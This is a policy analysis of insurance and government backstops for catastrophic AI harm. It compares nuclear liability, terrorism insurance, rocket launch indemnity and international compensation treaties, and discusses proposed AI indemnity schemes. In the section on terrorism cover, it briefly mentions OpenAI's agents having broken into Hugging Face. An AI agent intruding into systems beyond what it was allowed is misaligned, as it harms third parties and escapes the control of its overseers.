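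The act had paid the neighbours promptly, but it was never meant to cover damage to the plant itself. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance. Its customers, other utilities, two states and the federal government helped pay the rest. Utilities then set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and the NRC now requires owners of large plants to carry $1.06 billion of property insurance to pay for making a damaged site safe.

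A worse accident could easily exhaust the pool. In 2023 Japan's government estimated compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster at about 9 trillion yen, or roughly $60 billion. That is nearly four times the total available per incident in the United States, which the American Nuclear Society puts at about $16.1 billion.

### Whether nuclear operators took less care

The flat charges don't directly reward owners for safety, but insurers and other owners can still pressure a careless plant. Trout describes regular inspections by American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of this liability cover. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that also inspects plants. After one utility ignored warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

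This is good evidence that an industry can discipline a careless member, but weaker evidence that insurance was the reason. The industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island, when the NRC was also tightening its rules and the public had lost trust in nuclear power. An accident that harms the neighbours usually also ruins a reactor worth billions of dollars, so owners have a strong reason to prevent accidents even if their liability is capped. An AI developer may lack that reason, because a model can harm third parties without damaging the cluster it runs on.

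Pooling the losses may also improve safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a reason to support inspections of its rivals. The size of any effect on safety is unknown, because nobody can compare these plants with similar American plants outside the scheme.

### Terrorism insurance

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, commercial property and liability policies generally covered terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and insurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer terrorism coverage in most kinds of commercial policy, on much the same terms as their other coverage. Customers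 may decline it, and the act doesn't set its price.

Federal money is available only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States, and be part of an effort to coerce the American public or government. The secretary can't certify an act that causes less than $5 million of insurance losses. If an act is part of a war declared by Congress, the secretary can certify it only for workers' compensation coverage.

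Insured losses across the industry must then exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the scheme covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. For example, an insurer with $2 billion of such premiums and $1.4 billion of claims would pay the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $600 million in total. The government would pay the other $800 million.

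Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything for insured losses above $100 billion in a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a modelled attack on nuclear plants with losses of more than $240 billion, at least $140 billion of which would be above that limit.

The Treasury charges nothing in advance. After an attack, such as one on a data centre, it recovers money through surcharges on commercial policies, including those of unrelated businesses and of customers who had declined terrorism cover. If insurers' own payments total less than a threshold, set at $58.7 billion for 2026, the Treasury must collect 140% of the federal money it has to recover. Above that threshold, it can choose not to recover the money, and taxpayers may bear the cost.

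### Terrorism cover so far

The Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so the scheme has paid no claims. From 2003 to 2025 insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums, and captives earned another $13.1 billion. Much of that money was for covering losses that insurers would have to bear themselves, rather than risk borne by the government.

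Congress has shifted more of the risk to insurers over time. In 2003 the government would have paid 90% of an insurer's losses above a deductible of 7% of premiums. The threshold for recovering federal money is the three-year average of the industry's combined deductibles. It's now $58.7 billion, about as large as the insured loss from the 2001 attacks. The government would still pay after an attack of that size, because some insurers would face heavy claims and others almost none. The U.S. Department of the Treasury reports that private reinsurance has grown significantly but still can't absorb the whole risk.

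There is little evidence about moral hazard. The Treasury's yearly survey covers premiums and insured values, but not whether insured owners spend less on guards or barriers. Prices do vary with location even with federal support, so a company choosing where to build still gets some warning about the risk. Where insurers charge for terrorism risk in workers' compensation policies, that charge makes up 19% of the premium in Washington, DC, and 0.3% in Vermont.

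Captives may have a larger incentive problem. The captive in the earlier example collected $20 million a year and covered the first $500 million of any loss. If it had a state licence and covered terrorism, its deductible would be only $4 million. After a certified attack that cost it $500 million, it would pay about $103 million and the government would pay $397 million. Its parent company would have obtained that federal protection by paying premiums to its own subsidiary.

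The scheme expires on 31 December 2027. By June 2026 a House committee had voted 51 to 2 for a bill to extend it through 2034, and 23 senators were sponsoring a bill with the same end date, but neither had become law. A one-year policy that starts in mid-2027 would run past the current expiry date, and construction policies can run for several years. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association told the Treasury that insurers would begin excluding terrorism from policies starting after 1 January 2027 if Congress hadn't acted.

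### The simulated attack on Virginia's data centres

Every year the Treasury asks insurers how much a hypothetical attack would cost them. The question is part of its "data call", which began as a voluntary survey in 2016 and became compulsory in 2017. The scenario changes each year (Federal Register, 2026), and small insurers don't have to estimate its cost.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet as it leaves Dulles airport and fly it to Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. They detonate explosives on board, equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, about 70 metres above the ground. Everything within 500 metres stops working, including eleven data centres, and a nearby substation is hit. Insurers are to assume that buildings within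 100 metres are total losses and that those between 300 and 500 metres away suffer 25% property damage.

At the same moment, the group activates malware it had already planted at a large cloud provider, and all the provider's American services fail. A quarter of them return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and the rest after a week. Businesses that depend on the provider lose income, and some claim for it under their cyber insurance.

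The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Instructions for Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) 2026 Data Call* (2026) tell insurers to separate what policyholders, insurers, reinsurers and the government would each pay. Adding up the published results for the different types of insurer gives these totals:

| | Property and workers' compensation | Cyber | Both, as one event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
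| Insured loss | $1.6 billion | $12.9 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Federal payment | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

Insurers reported the last column separately, so it doesn't exactly equal the sum of the other two. The government would have to recover 140% of its payment, or about $6.8 billion, from commercial policyholders. It would pay nearly half of the captives' losses but only about a quarter of other insurers' losses, which fits the concern about captives' small deductibles.

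Cyber claims account for almost 90% of the total, so businesses far from Ashburn would make most of the claims. The $1.6 billion for property and injured workers, which looks small for eleven data centres, is a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding because it leaves out damage that owners hadn't insured against terrorism or had agreed to bear themselves.

The cyber figure may be too high for a single attack, because each insurer could choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. If one insurer chose Amazon and another chose Microsoft, the total combines losses from two different disasters. The scenario also leaves out some of the hardest disputes. Insurers must assume that the Treasury certifies the attack quickly and that exclusions for damage to critical infrastructure don't apply, and they must ignore lawsuits and regulatory fines.

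Carpenter and colleagues value the exercise because it combines the scenarios of a war game with insurers' skill at estimating losses, and they put the programme's yearly cost at only $4 million to $7 million. They want a similar exercise for AI. However, the data call helps insurers estimate the cost of an attack (L in the earlier formula) but not its probability (p), so they can use it to set a coverage limit but not to work out a fair premium.

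### Rocket launches

A company that launches rockets under a federal licence must be able to pay for damage it causes to others, usually through insurance. The Federal Aviation Administration calculates how much cover each launch needs, an amount it calls the maximum probable loss. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance. The law limits the requirement to $500 million, or less if insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable price.

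The government may then pay claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. Suppose a launch needs $200 million of insurance and the rocket causes $6 billion of damage. Insurers would pay $200 million, the government could pay about $4 billion, and the company would owe the remaining $1.8 billion. Congress would first have to approve the federal money, so the promise involves some political risk. The company, its customers and its contractors also agree not to sue one another, and each bears its own losses.

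The government charges no fee for this protection. If the FAA's calculation is right, a fair fee would be about $100 per launch, the average cost of a 1 in 10 million chance of a $1 billion federal payment. The larger risk is that the calculation is wrong. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA still valued each casualty at $3 million, a figure it had used since 1988. If that figure is too low, launch companies buy too little insurance and the government bears more of the risk.

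No claim is known to have exceeded a launch company's insurance, so the government hasn't paid anything. This is weak evidence about whether the government's promise to cover larger claims creates moral hazard, because launch companies also lose their rockets in accidents and must meet FAA safety rules. A 2015 law limited the promise to launches whose licence applications were received by 30 September 2025. Launches with later applications are covered only if Congress has extended that date, as it had done several times before.

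### Comparing the three schemes

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism | Rocket launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the public charge for its risk? | A flat fee at first, but nothing now for possible relief above the pool | Nothing in advance, but surcharges after an attack | No |
| Did private cover grow? | From $60 million to $500 million per site, but it shrank after inflation | Yes, and insurers now bear a larger share | The most a company must buy has stayed at $500 million |
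| Largest test | About $71 million, at Three Mile Island | No certified attack | No known claim above the insurance |

Dollar figures can exaggerate the growth in nuclear coverage, because $60 million in 1957 was worth roughly $700 million in today's money. The law, as published by OpenJurist, requires large plants to have as much liability insurance as the private market offers, so the requirement can rise as insurers offer more. But the total available for victims grew mainly because the industry agreed to share its losses. For rocket launches, inflation has cut the value of the $500 million ceiling by more than 60% since 1988, while the federal layer has risen with prices, so the public now bears more of the risk.

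None of the schemes has paid for a disaster costing billions of dollars. Their records show that they can operate for decades at little public expense, but not whether Congress would keep to the limits after a catastrophe. If a nuclear accident caused $60 billion of damage, about $44 billion would remain unpaid after the pool ran out. Congress would then face the Samaritan's dilemma that a scheme agreed in advance was meant to prevent.

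### An attack on a cluster and an accident caused by a model

The terrorism scheme could already apply to an attack on an American cluster if the Treasury certified the attack and the owner had bought terrorism cover. In 2025, policies with some terrorism cover accounted for 66% of the relevant premiums in Virginia and 50% in Texas. These figures include all kinds of business, so the share among data centres may differ.

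The scheme reimburses insurers, so it doesn't cover losses above the owner's insurance limit. If terrorists did $16 billion of damage to the hypothetical $25 billion campus, the owner would still bear $10.1 billion, just as it would after the tornado. The scheme wouldn't have helped Amazon in the Gulf either, because the damage was outside the United States.

Cyberattacks are harder to fit into the federal terrorism backstop. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) gives the example of NotPetya, malware that began in Ukraine in 2017 and spread to the Americas. The Treasury could certify an attack that started abroad if it caused damage in the United States, but it would also have to decide whether the attackers wanted to coerce Americans. Criminals who disable a cluster only to collect a ransom probably wouldn't qualify. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) told the Treasury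 that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the cyber risk that companies insure. It wants a separate federal reinsurance programme, partly because AI tools could find one flaw that exposes thousands of organisations at once.

An accident caused by a model would almost certainly fall outside the terrorism scheme, which requires an attempt to coerce the public or the government. Nobody was attempting that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A terrorist attack that used a model might meet the test, but a victim whose policy excluded all AI losses could still go unpaid, because the law lets insurers apply their ordinary exclusions to terrorism. The scheme also leaves out professional liability insurance, one of the policies most likely to cover a software company's mistakes.

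The other two schemes would pay out only if the model caused a nuclear accident or a rocket crash. If a model disabled a reactor's safety systems, the plant's insurance and the industry pool would compensate the neighbours. That cover extends to anyone liable for the accident, so it would probably protect the AI developer too. None of the three schemes would compensate patients if the same model shut down a hospital.

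## How harm beyond the home country changes the calculation

An AI model can do harm in any country with an internet connection, but the backstops for nuclear plants, terrorism and rocket launches each belong to a single country. This affects safety as well as compensation, because a government that weighs only the harm to its own people may demand too little care from the operators it hosts, much as a judgment-proof company takes too little care.

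### One precaution and three ways to count the harm

Suppose a hypothetical failure would cost the world $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. The operator is worth $50 billion and can't lose more than that, so it counts only $5 million a year. Its home country would bear 20% of the harm, so it counts $20 million a year. A precaution that costs $15 million a year would halve the chance of the failure.

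| | Loss it counts | Expected loss per year | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $15 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | $50 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | no |
| Home country | $200 billion | $20 million | $10 million | no |
| World | $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million | yes |

The operator refuses to take the precaution, and its government has no selfish reason to overrule it, although the precaution would save the world more than three times its cost. The operator would act voluntarily only if it had at least $300 billion to lose, and the government would require the precaution only if the country bore at least 30% of the harm.

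A small host country has even less reason to require the precaution. If it would bear 1% of the harm, the precaution saves it $500,000 a year. It might do better to leave the precaution out of its rules and attract clusters from stricter countries.

Countries could solve this by agreement. If five countries would each bear 20% of the harm, each could contribute $3 million towards the precaution and save $10 million. But a country that stayed out while the other four paid would still save $10 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Two of the five could also split the full $15 million cost and save $20 million between them, though the other three would then benefit without paying.

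### What domestic insurance and backstops leave out

Compulsory insurance can fix the operator's incentives only for the victims it covers. Suppose the insurer can see whether the operator takes the precaution and charges a premium equal to the expected claims. If the law requires cover only for harm at home, the premium is $20 million a year and the precaution lowers it by $10 million, so the operator still refuses to take it. Requiring cover for victims everywhere raises the premium to $100 million and the saving from the precaution to $50 million, so the operator takes it. However, no insurer sells anything like $1 trillion of cover.

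A public backstop has the same problem if the government charges for it. A scheme that pays only domestic victims would have expected payouts of $20 million a year, and a fee based on that figure would be a fifth of the expected harm the operator imposes on the world. The fee could cover the scheme's payouts and still be too low to make the precaution profitable for the operator.

A backstop can leave foreign victims worse off than they would be without one. Many backstops limit the operator's liability and provide public money to compensate victims. If the limit applied to every claim in the home country's courts but only residents could receive the money, foreigners would lose part of their right to sue and get nothing in exchange.

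Victims abroad are also less able to count on relief after the event. Trout argued that governments can't credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster, but that argument is most convincing for victims who vote. A legislature that refused to help its own country's hospitals would face angry constituents, while refusing to help hospitals in Kenya would cause it much less political trouble.

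### When every country needs money at once

Insurance for a local disaster works partly because the rest of the world is unharmed. If a tornado destroys a campus in Texas, reinsurers in Zurich and investors in Tokyo can pay for some of the damage. A faulty model that stopped payments and closed factories in fifty countries would hurt those reinsurers and investors too.

An imaginary reinsurer with $50 billion of capital that has promised $10 billion to insurers in each of 20 countries could easily pay for a disaster in one of them. If insurers in all 20 countries claim at once, it owes $200 billion and can pay at most a quarter of that. It would probably pay less, because its capital is in shares and bonds that would have lost value in the same disaster.

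Governments borrow some of the money they need after a disaster from abroad, which would be harder after a worldwide failure. Many governments would want to borrow in the same month, while their tax receipts were falling and foreign savers had losses of their own. Countries that usually send aid might need it themselves.

The size of the loss matters as well as its spread. A loss of $1 trillion is a little under 1% of what the world produces in a year, and a rich home country could pay its $200 billion share. If the loss were 50 times larger, that share would be $10 trillion, more than the US federal government spends in a year. A much smaller loss could exceed what a small country can pay. A country with a national income of $100 billion could promise to cover $200 billion of damage from a cluster it hosts, but it probably couldn't keep that promise.

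A government backstop is worthless to victims if the state can't pay, but inability to pay doesn't by itself make a government careless. Its own people suffer the domestic part of the harm whether or not anyone compensates them, so a government that cares about them still has a reason to prevent it. A judgment-proof company lacks that reason because its victims are strangers.

Compensation is meaningless for a loss that nobody survives, because there would be no insurer to pay and no victim to receive the money. Trout notes that governments too are judgment-proof against existential risks. Money is therefore useful only if it makes the event less likely. A charge that developers pay beforehand could influence their behaviour or fund research, but a promise to pay afterwards could not.

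Lawyers who work on cross-border harm prefer prevention even for much smaller losses. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote in its commentary on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that prevention, rather than compensation, "should be a preferred policy".

### The nuclear treaties

Governments have done the most work on cross-border harm for nuclear accidents. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a factsheet from an industry body for nuclear transport, sets out the rules that the main treaties share. Only the plant's operator is liable, even if it wasn't at fault. Most countries cap the amount, though Germany, Japan and Switzerland don't. The operator must have insurance or another guarantee that it can pay. Victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened, and its courts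 may not discriminate by nationality or residence. The other treaty members enforce the judgment.

The treaties differ in how much money they require and which foreign victims they protect. Two of the minimums are in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit based on several currencies. The 300 million SDR in the table is roughly $400 million.

| Treaty | Minimum liability of the operator | Foreign victims it covers |
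| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Convention, mainly Western European | €700 million | those in member countries, in countries with no nuclear installations, and in some others by mutual arrangement |
| Vienna Convention of 1963 | $5 million at the 1963 value of gold, so much more today | those in member countries |
| Revised Vienna Convention of 1997 | 300 million SDR | those in any country, though a member may exclude nuclear countries that don't offer equivalent benefits |
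| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) of 1997 | 300 million SDR | those in member countries, and others if another treaty or national law includes them |

The Paris Convention covers people in countries that have no nuclear installations, even if those countries never joined it. A comparable rule for AI would protect a Kenyan hospital without requiring Kenya to pay into a scheme for clusters it doesn't have.

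Of the four, only the CSC is both open to every country and backed by a shared fund. All members contribute to the fund once damage exceeds the national amount. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) put the fund at about £120 million per accident, of which Britain would pay about £6.6 million. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, half of the fund is for victims in all member countries and the other half is only for those outside the country where the plant is. Reserving money for victims abroad is unusual, because most public schemes favour victims at home. But the fund pays nothing for damage in non-member countries, and a member may exclude those countries from its national amount as well.

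Suppose an accident does $1 billion of damage in each of three countries: the one with the plant, a neighbour that belongs to the CSC and a neighbour that doesn't. The plant's country has set the operator's liability at the minimum and excludes non-members from compensation. About $400 million would be available from the operator and $160 million from the fund. Victims at home would receive $240 million and those in the member country $320 million, so even the best-protected group would recover less than a third of its losses. Victims in the non-member country would receive nothing from either source.

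The CSC took effect in 2015, 18 years after its adoption. Its members in 2025 were Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and Britain joined on 1 January 2026, according to the UK government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* (2026). France, Russia and China were not members, but the CSC still covered about 180 power reactors in September 2023, more than any other nuclear liability treaty.

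The cost of joining the nuclear compensation convention put off countries without reactors. The Embassy of Ghana in Austria's *Ghana Signs Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* gives this as the reason only three African states had joined. Countries with nuclear power already supplied more than 90% of the fund, so the rest had to share less than £12 million per accident. In January 2026 the members agreed to remove the charge for countries without reactors, but the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) takes effect only when every member has ratified it. Britain hadn't done so by April. If contributions this small kept countries out, a treaty with a fund large enough for AI catastrophes would be much harder to agree.

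Suttenberg (2016), in *Who Pays?*, judged that the nuclear treaties work for accidents that do less than about $1 billion of environmental damage across borders and become increasingly untenable above that. His example is a French plant that contaminates the Black Forest in Germany. A French court would decide which clean-up measures were reasonable, and the bill would probably exceed both the operator's insurance and its assets. The French government would probably pay the rest if the contamination were in France, but Germany would have to pay for its own clean-up or bring a claim against France. Germany ought to win that claim, though only after years of litigation.

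In the $1 trillion example, the home country would require the precaution if it expected to pay foreign victims at least $100 billion, an eighth of their losses. The minimum amounts under the CSC total about $560 million from all sources. They help some victims, but they are far too small to affect whether a government requires precautions against a disaster on that scale.

### What Chernobyl's foreign victims could claim

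The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, then in the Soviet Union, spread measurable radiation as far as Canada and Japan. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) cites estimates that the accident cost hundreds of billions of dollars in its first two decades. The Soviet Union had not joined any nuclear liability treaty, so victims abroad depended on ordinary law or on help from their own governments. The Soviet government is not known to have paid any foreign victims.

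Many people outside the Soviet Union sought compensation for the Chernobyl accident. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* records that the European Parliament called for compensation for Western European farmers, Oregon said it would bill Moscow $73,000 for radiation tests, and an Italian farmer sued for $730. West Germany demanded repayment because its own law required it to compensate its farmers, so German taxpayers were paying for a Soviet accident. Malone concluded that the Soviet Union was certainly responsible under international law, but that recovery was uncertain and enforcement "virtually impossible".

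Earlier cases support the view that the law was clearer than its enforcement. In 1941 an arbitration panel held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged forests in Washington state. The panel required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, and it could rule only because Canada and the United States had signed a treaty to submit the dispute. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for damage to British warships because it must have known about mines in its waters and gave no warning. A government might face a similar claim if it knew that an AI model on its territory was attacking foreign hospitals and gave no warning.

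The International Court of Justice can judge a state only with that state's consent. The Soviet Union had never accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*. The United States stopped accepting it in October 1985, six months before the Chernobyl accident. The US withdrawal matters for AI because many of the largest clusters are American.

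Countries that expect to face claims themselves also have a reason not to strengthen the rules by bringing a claim. Britain's agriculture minister said the government was considering one but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might use it as a precedent to claim for acid rain from British power stations.

Countries may also join a liability treaty because they fear being harmed by an accident abroad. Bellona (2005), an environmental group, reported that Russia was ratifying the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability 19 years after Chernobyl. Supporters pointed out that several nearby countries used nuclear power and that without the treaty Russia couldn't have claimed for an accident there. A country that trains powerful models may want a similar right to claim for harm caused by its rivals' models. Countries with no training clusters can't offer the same bargain, because other countries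 don't need protection from them.

The International Law Commission has tried to write general rules for hazardous activities instead of separate treaties for each industry. The Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) reproduces the commission's draft, which aims at "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims of cross-border damage. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that the UN General Assembly "took note" of this draft and of the commission's earlier one on prevention, which does not oblige any country to pay.

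### What the Soviet Union paid for Cosmos 954

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which has about 100 member countries, a state that launches an object must itself pay for the damage the object does on the ground, with no maximum and whether or not anyone was at fault. The International Trade Centre's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* explains that if two states launch something together, each is liable for all the damage. The treaty doesn't cover the launching state's own nationals, so it protects foreigners, who are the people a domestic scheme is most likely to leave out.

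In theory, this solves the problem in the $1 trillion example, because a home country that owed foreign victims the full $800 billion would count all $100 million of expected harm and require the precaution. The rule on joint launches would also help if one country's company trained a model in Texas and ran it on servers in Norway, because victims could claim from whichever state could pay.

States have tested the treaty only once. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada, with American help, spent more than C$6 million finding and removing it, according to McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties*. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement", in the words of the protocol in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*.

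Canada recovered about half of what it had claimed, more than three years after the crash. Its real loss was larger than its claim. *After the Fall*, an analysis of the case in a Canadian law journal, explains that the government claimed only its extra costs, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and didn't ask for interest. The settlement didn't expressly admit liability.

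Canada still did much better than Chernobyl's neighbours did with the same government, and the treaty is a likely reason. But C$3 million was trivial for a superpower, so the case doesn't show that a state would honour an unlimited promise after a disaster costing hundreds of billions. The debris was also easy to trace to its owner, whereas investigators may never establish which country's model carried out a cyberattack. Only states can bring claims under the treaty, so a foreign hospital would have to persuade its own government to pursue one, perhaps against an ally.

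### The oil spill funds

Under the oil spill treaties, industry pays most of the compensation. A tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and a large tanker must carry insurance. If the damage exceeds that limit, an international fund covers the rest, up to a combined total of 203 million SDR (about $280 million). A supplementary fund raises that total to 750 million SDR (about $1 billion) for spills that affect its members. More than 120 countries belong to the main fund and about 30 to the supplementary one. The United States has its own scheme instead.

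Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for both funds, so an importer in one member country helps pay for a spill in another, whichever ship was involved. Coverage depends on where the damage happens, not on the ship's flag. A coastal state can therefore protect its people by joining, even if the shipowner's country hasn't.

A similar AI fund could cover a country whose government had joined even if the developer's government had refused, but it would need a reliable source of money. Officials can measure oil when it arrives at ports, and spills have happened often enough for members to know roughly what they cost. AI services cross borders as data, which is harder to measure, and a fund for a very rare disaster would either collect nothing for decades or build up money that governments might be tempted to spend. Even the larger oil limit is only about a thousandth of the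 $1 trillion loss.

### Benefits that cross borders

The model so far includes harm abroad but not benefits abroad, such as those to foreign hospitals and businesses that use AI services, so it may overstate how reckless the home country is. If the home country receives 20% of a cluster's benefits and bears 20% of the harm, it will allow the cluster exactly when the world gains overall. For example, if a cluster brought the world $120 million a year in benefits against the $100 million of expected harm, the home country would receive $24 million in benefits and bear $20 million of expected harm.

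The home country's shares of the benefits and the harm probably aren't equal. The operator's profits, jobs and taxes are concentrated at home, as is any military advantage. If the home country received half of the benefits, it would allow a cluster that brought the world only $50 million a year in benefits, since its own $25 million would exceed the $20 million of harm it counted. A country with a small share of the benefits would make the opposite mistake and reject clusters whose benefits to the world exceed their harm.

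Equal shares wouldn't settle whether to require the precaution either, because the home country may bear the whole $15 million cost and receive only a fifth of the gain. But the operator may be able to pass the cost on to foreign customers. If 80% of its customers are foreign and it can raise its prices to cover the cost, people at home pay only $3 million for a precaution that saves them $10 million, so their government should require it. The same would be true if foreigners paid only a third of the cost. However, the operator can pass on the cost only if its rivals face similar costs, and developers in countries with no such rule would not.

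### Foreign courts and trade pressure

Foreign lawsuits can restore part of the missing incentive, particularly for harm that an operator can afford to pay for. Suppose a failure does $10 billion of damage, $8 billion of it abroad. An operator worth $50 billion would count only $2 billion as its own cost if foreigners can't collect, but the full $10 billion if they can. A large AI company usually has offices, customers and bank accounts in many countries, so a foreign court can seize some of its assets. This puts its foreign victims in a better position than Chernobyl's, who would have had to collect from a foreign state.

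Lawsuits add much less incentive to prevent the $1 trillion failure. The operator already counts the loss of everything it owns, and no court can take more. Its government has slightly more at stake if foreigners can collect, because they would receive $40 billion of the operator's $50 billion. If the operator's owners all live at home, the country's loss rises from $200 billion to $240 billion, and the precaution saves the country $12 million a year, which is still less than the precaution costs.

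A foreign government could instead bar the operator from selling its services there unless it takes the precaution. This works before an accident and doesn't depend on the operator's assets. The precaution costs the operator $12.5 million a year more than it saves, so the threat of losing any market that earns it more than that should be enough. One large economy could protect people in many others this way, because the operator would probably find it easier to make one cluster safe than to run separate clusters for each market.

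A threat to ban an operator's service has to be believable, and it may not be if businesses in the importing country depend on the service or the operator's home government might retaliate. A ban also does nothing about models that harm people in countries where the operator doesn't sell. And trade measures can hurt the wrong country. After Chernobyl, the European Economic Community stopped importing fresh food from Eastern Europe. According to Malone, this cost Poland $1 million in May 1986 alone, although Poland was a victim of the accident.

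### How much depends on the disputed probability

The 1 in 10,000 chance is an invented figure, and experts disagree widely about the real chance of an AI catastrophe, which affects each party's decision differently. If the loss and the cost of the precaution stay the same, the world should want the precaution whenever the yearly chance is above about 1 in 33,000. The home country should require it above about 1 in 6,700, and the operator should take it voluntarily above about 1 in 1,700.

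The gap between national and global interests therefore affects the decision only if the chance of catastrophic failure is between about 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 6,700. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a million should oppose this precaution whichever country bears the harm. Someone who thinks it is 1 in 100 should expect the operator to take the precaution out of self-interest, since it would save the operator $250 million a year. If the operator still refuses, the more likely explanations are that it disagrees about the risk or fears losing a race with its rivals.

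Past experience is still too limited to establish the true figure, as it is for the destruction of a cluster. The size of the loss and the effect of the precaution are just as uncertain. If the precaution cut the chance by a tenth instead of a half, it would reduce expected losses worldwide by only $10 million a year, less than it cost.

Cheaper precautions are easier to agree on. If the precaution in the example cost $2 million a year, the operator would pay for it without government pressure. At $8 million a year, the operator's home country would have reason to require it, even if that country ignored all foreign victims.

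## Proposed backstops for AI catastrophes

The United States has no public backstop specifically for accidents caused by AI models. Since 2024, researchers, insurers and policy institutes have proposed several, along with alternatives that rely on investors or courts instead of the state. Any of these would have to address the problem in the $1 trillion example, where a developer worth $50 billion had little reason to pay for a precaution that would have saved society more than three times its cost.

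### A federal indemnity with a fee for each training run

Trout proposed in 2024 that the federal government indemnify AI developers, promising to pay the damages they owe after a disaster. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of effective compute would have to join the program. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.

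A government agency would list possible disasters and estimate how much harm each would do. Every year or so, a panel of experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate how likely each disaster is. The government would use both estimates to set a fee that a developer would pay for each training run. Trout prefers this to reinsurance because developers would pay the fee directly rather than through an insurer.

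If one training run carried the whole 1 in 10,000 chance of the $1 trillion disaster, the fair fee would be $100 million. The $15 million precaution would halve the fee, saving $50 million, so the developer would take it. But if the agency counted only the $200 billion of domestic harm, the fee would be $20 million and the precaution would save only $10 million, less than it costs. Trout doesn't specify whose harm the agency should count.

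The fee also has to depend on what each developer does. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, and his sample survey question is about the likelihood of a disaster from an AI trained on a given amount. Careful and careless developers using the same amount would then pay the same fee, and they could lower it only by training a smaller model. Trout criticized the old nuclear fees on much the same grounds. He does mention individual fees, which the scheme would need in order to reward precautions.

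Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through a formula called quadratic financing. Developers would give to the projects they found useful, and the government would raise each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, of which $20 million would be public money. A single gift of $5 million would receive no public money. The formula rewards research that helps many developers, but it is vulnerable to fraud, since one developer could collect the $20 million by splitting a $5 million gift among five subsidiaries.

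### How the survey would reward honest answers

Disasters are too rare for anyone to check the experts' estimates against events. Trout therefore proposes paying the experts according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share of the answers and the geometric average of the predicted shares. Experts also earn money for accurately predicting the others' answers.

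The rule works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose experts have to call a risk high or low, and all of them start out believing that either 60% or 20% of the group will privately judge it high, with equal probability. An expert who judges it high now thinks the 60% figure is more likely, and predicts that half the group will agree with her. An expert who judges it low predicts that a third will say "high". If everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

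| Share who answer "high" | Average prediction | Score for "high" | Score for "low" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 43% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | 36% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

The expert who judges the risk high thinks the first row has a 75% chance, so she expects to score +0.11 by answering "high" and −0.19 by answering "low". The expert who judges it low expects +0.05 from an honest answer and −0.28 from a dishonest one.

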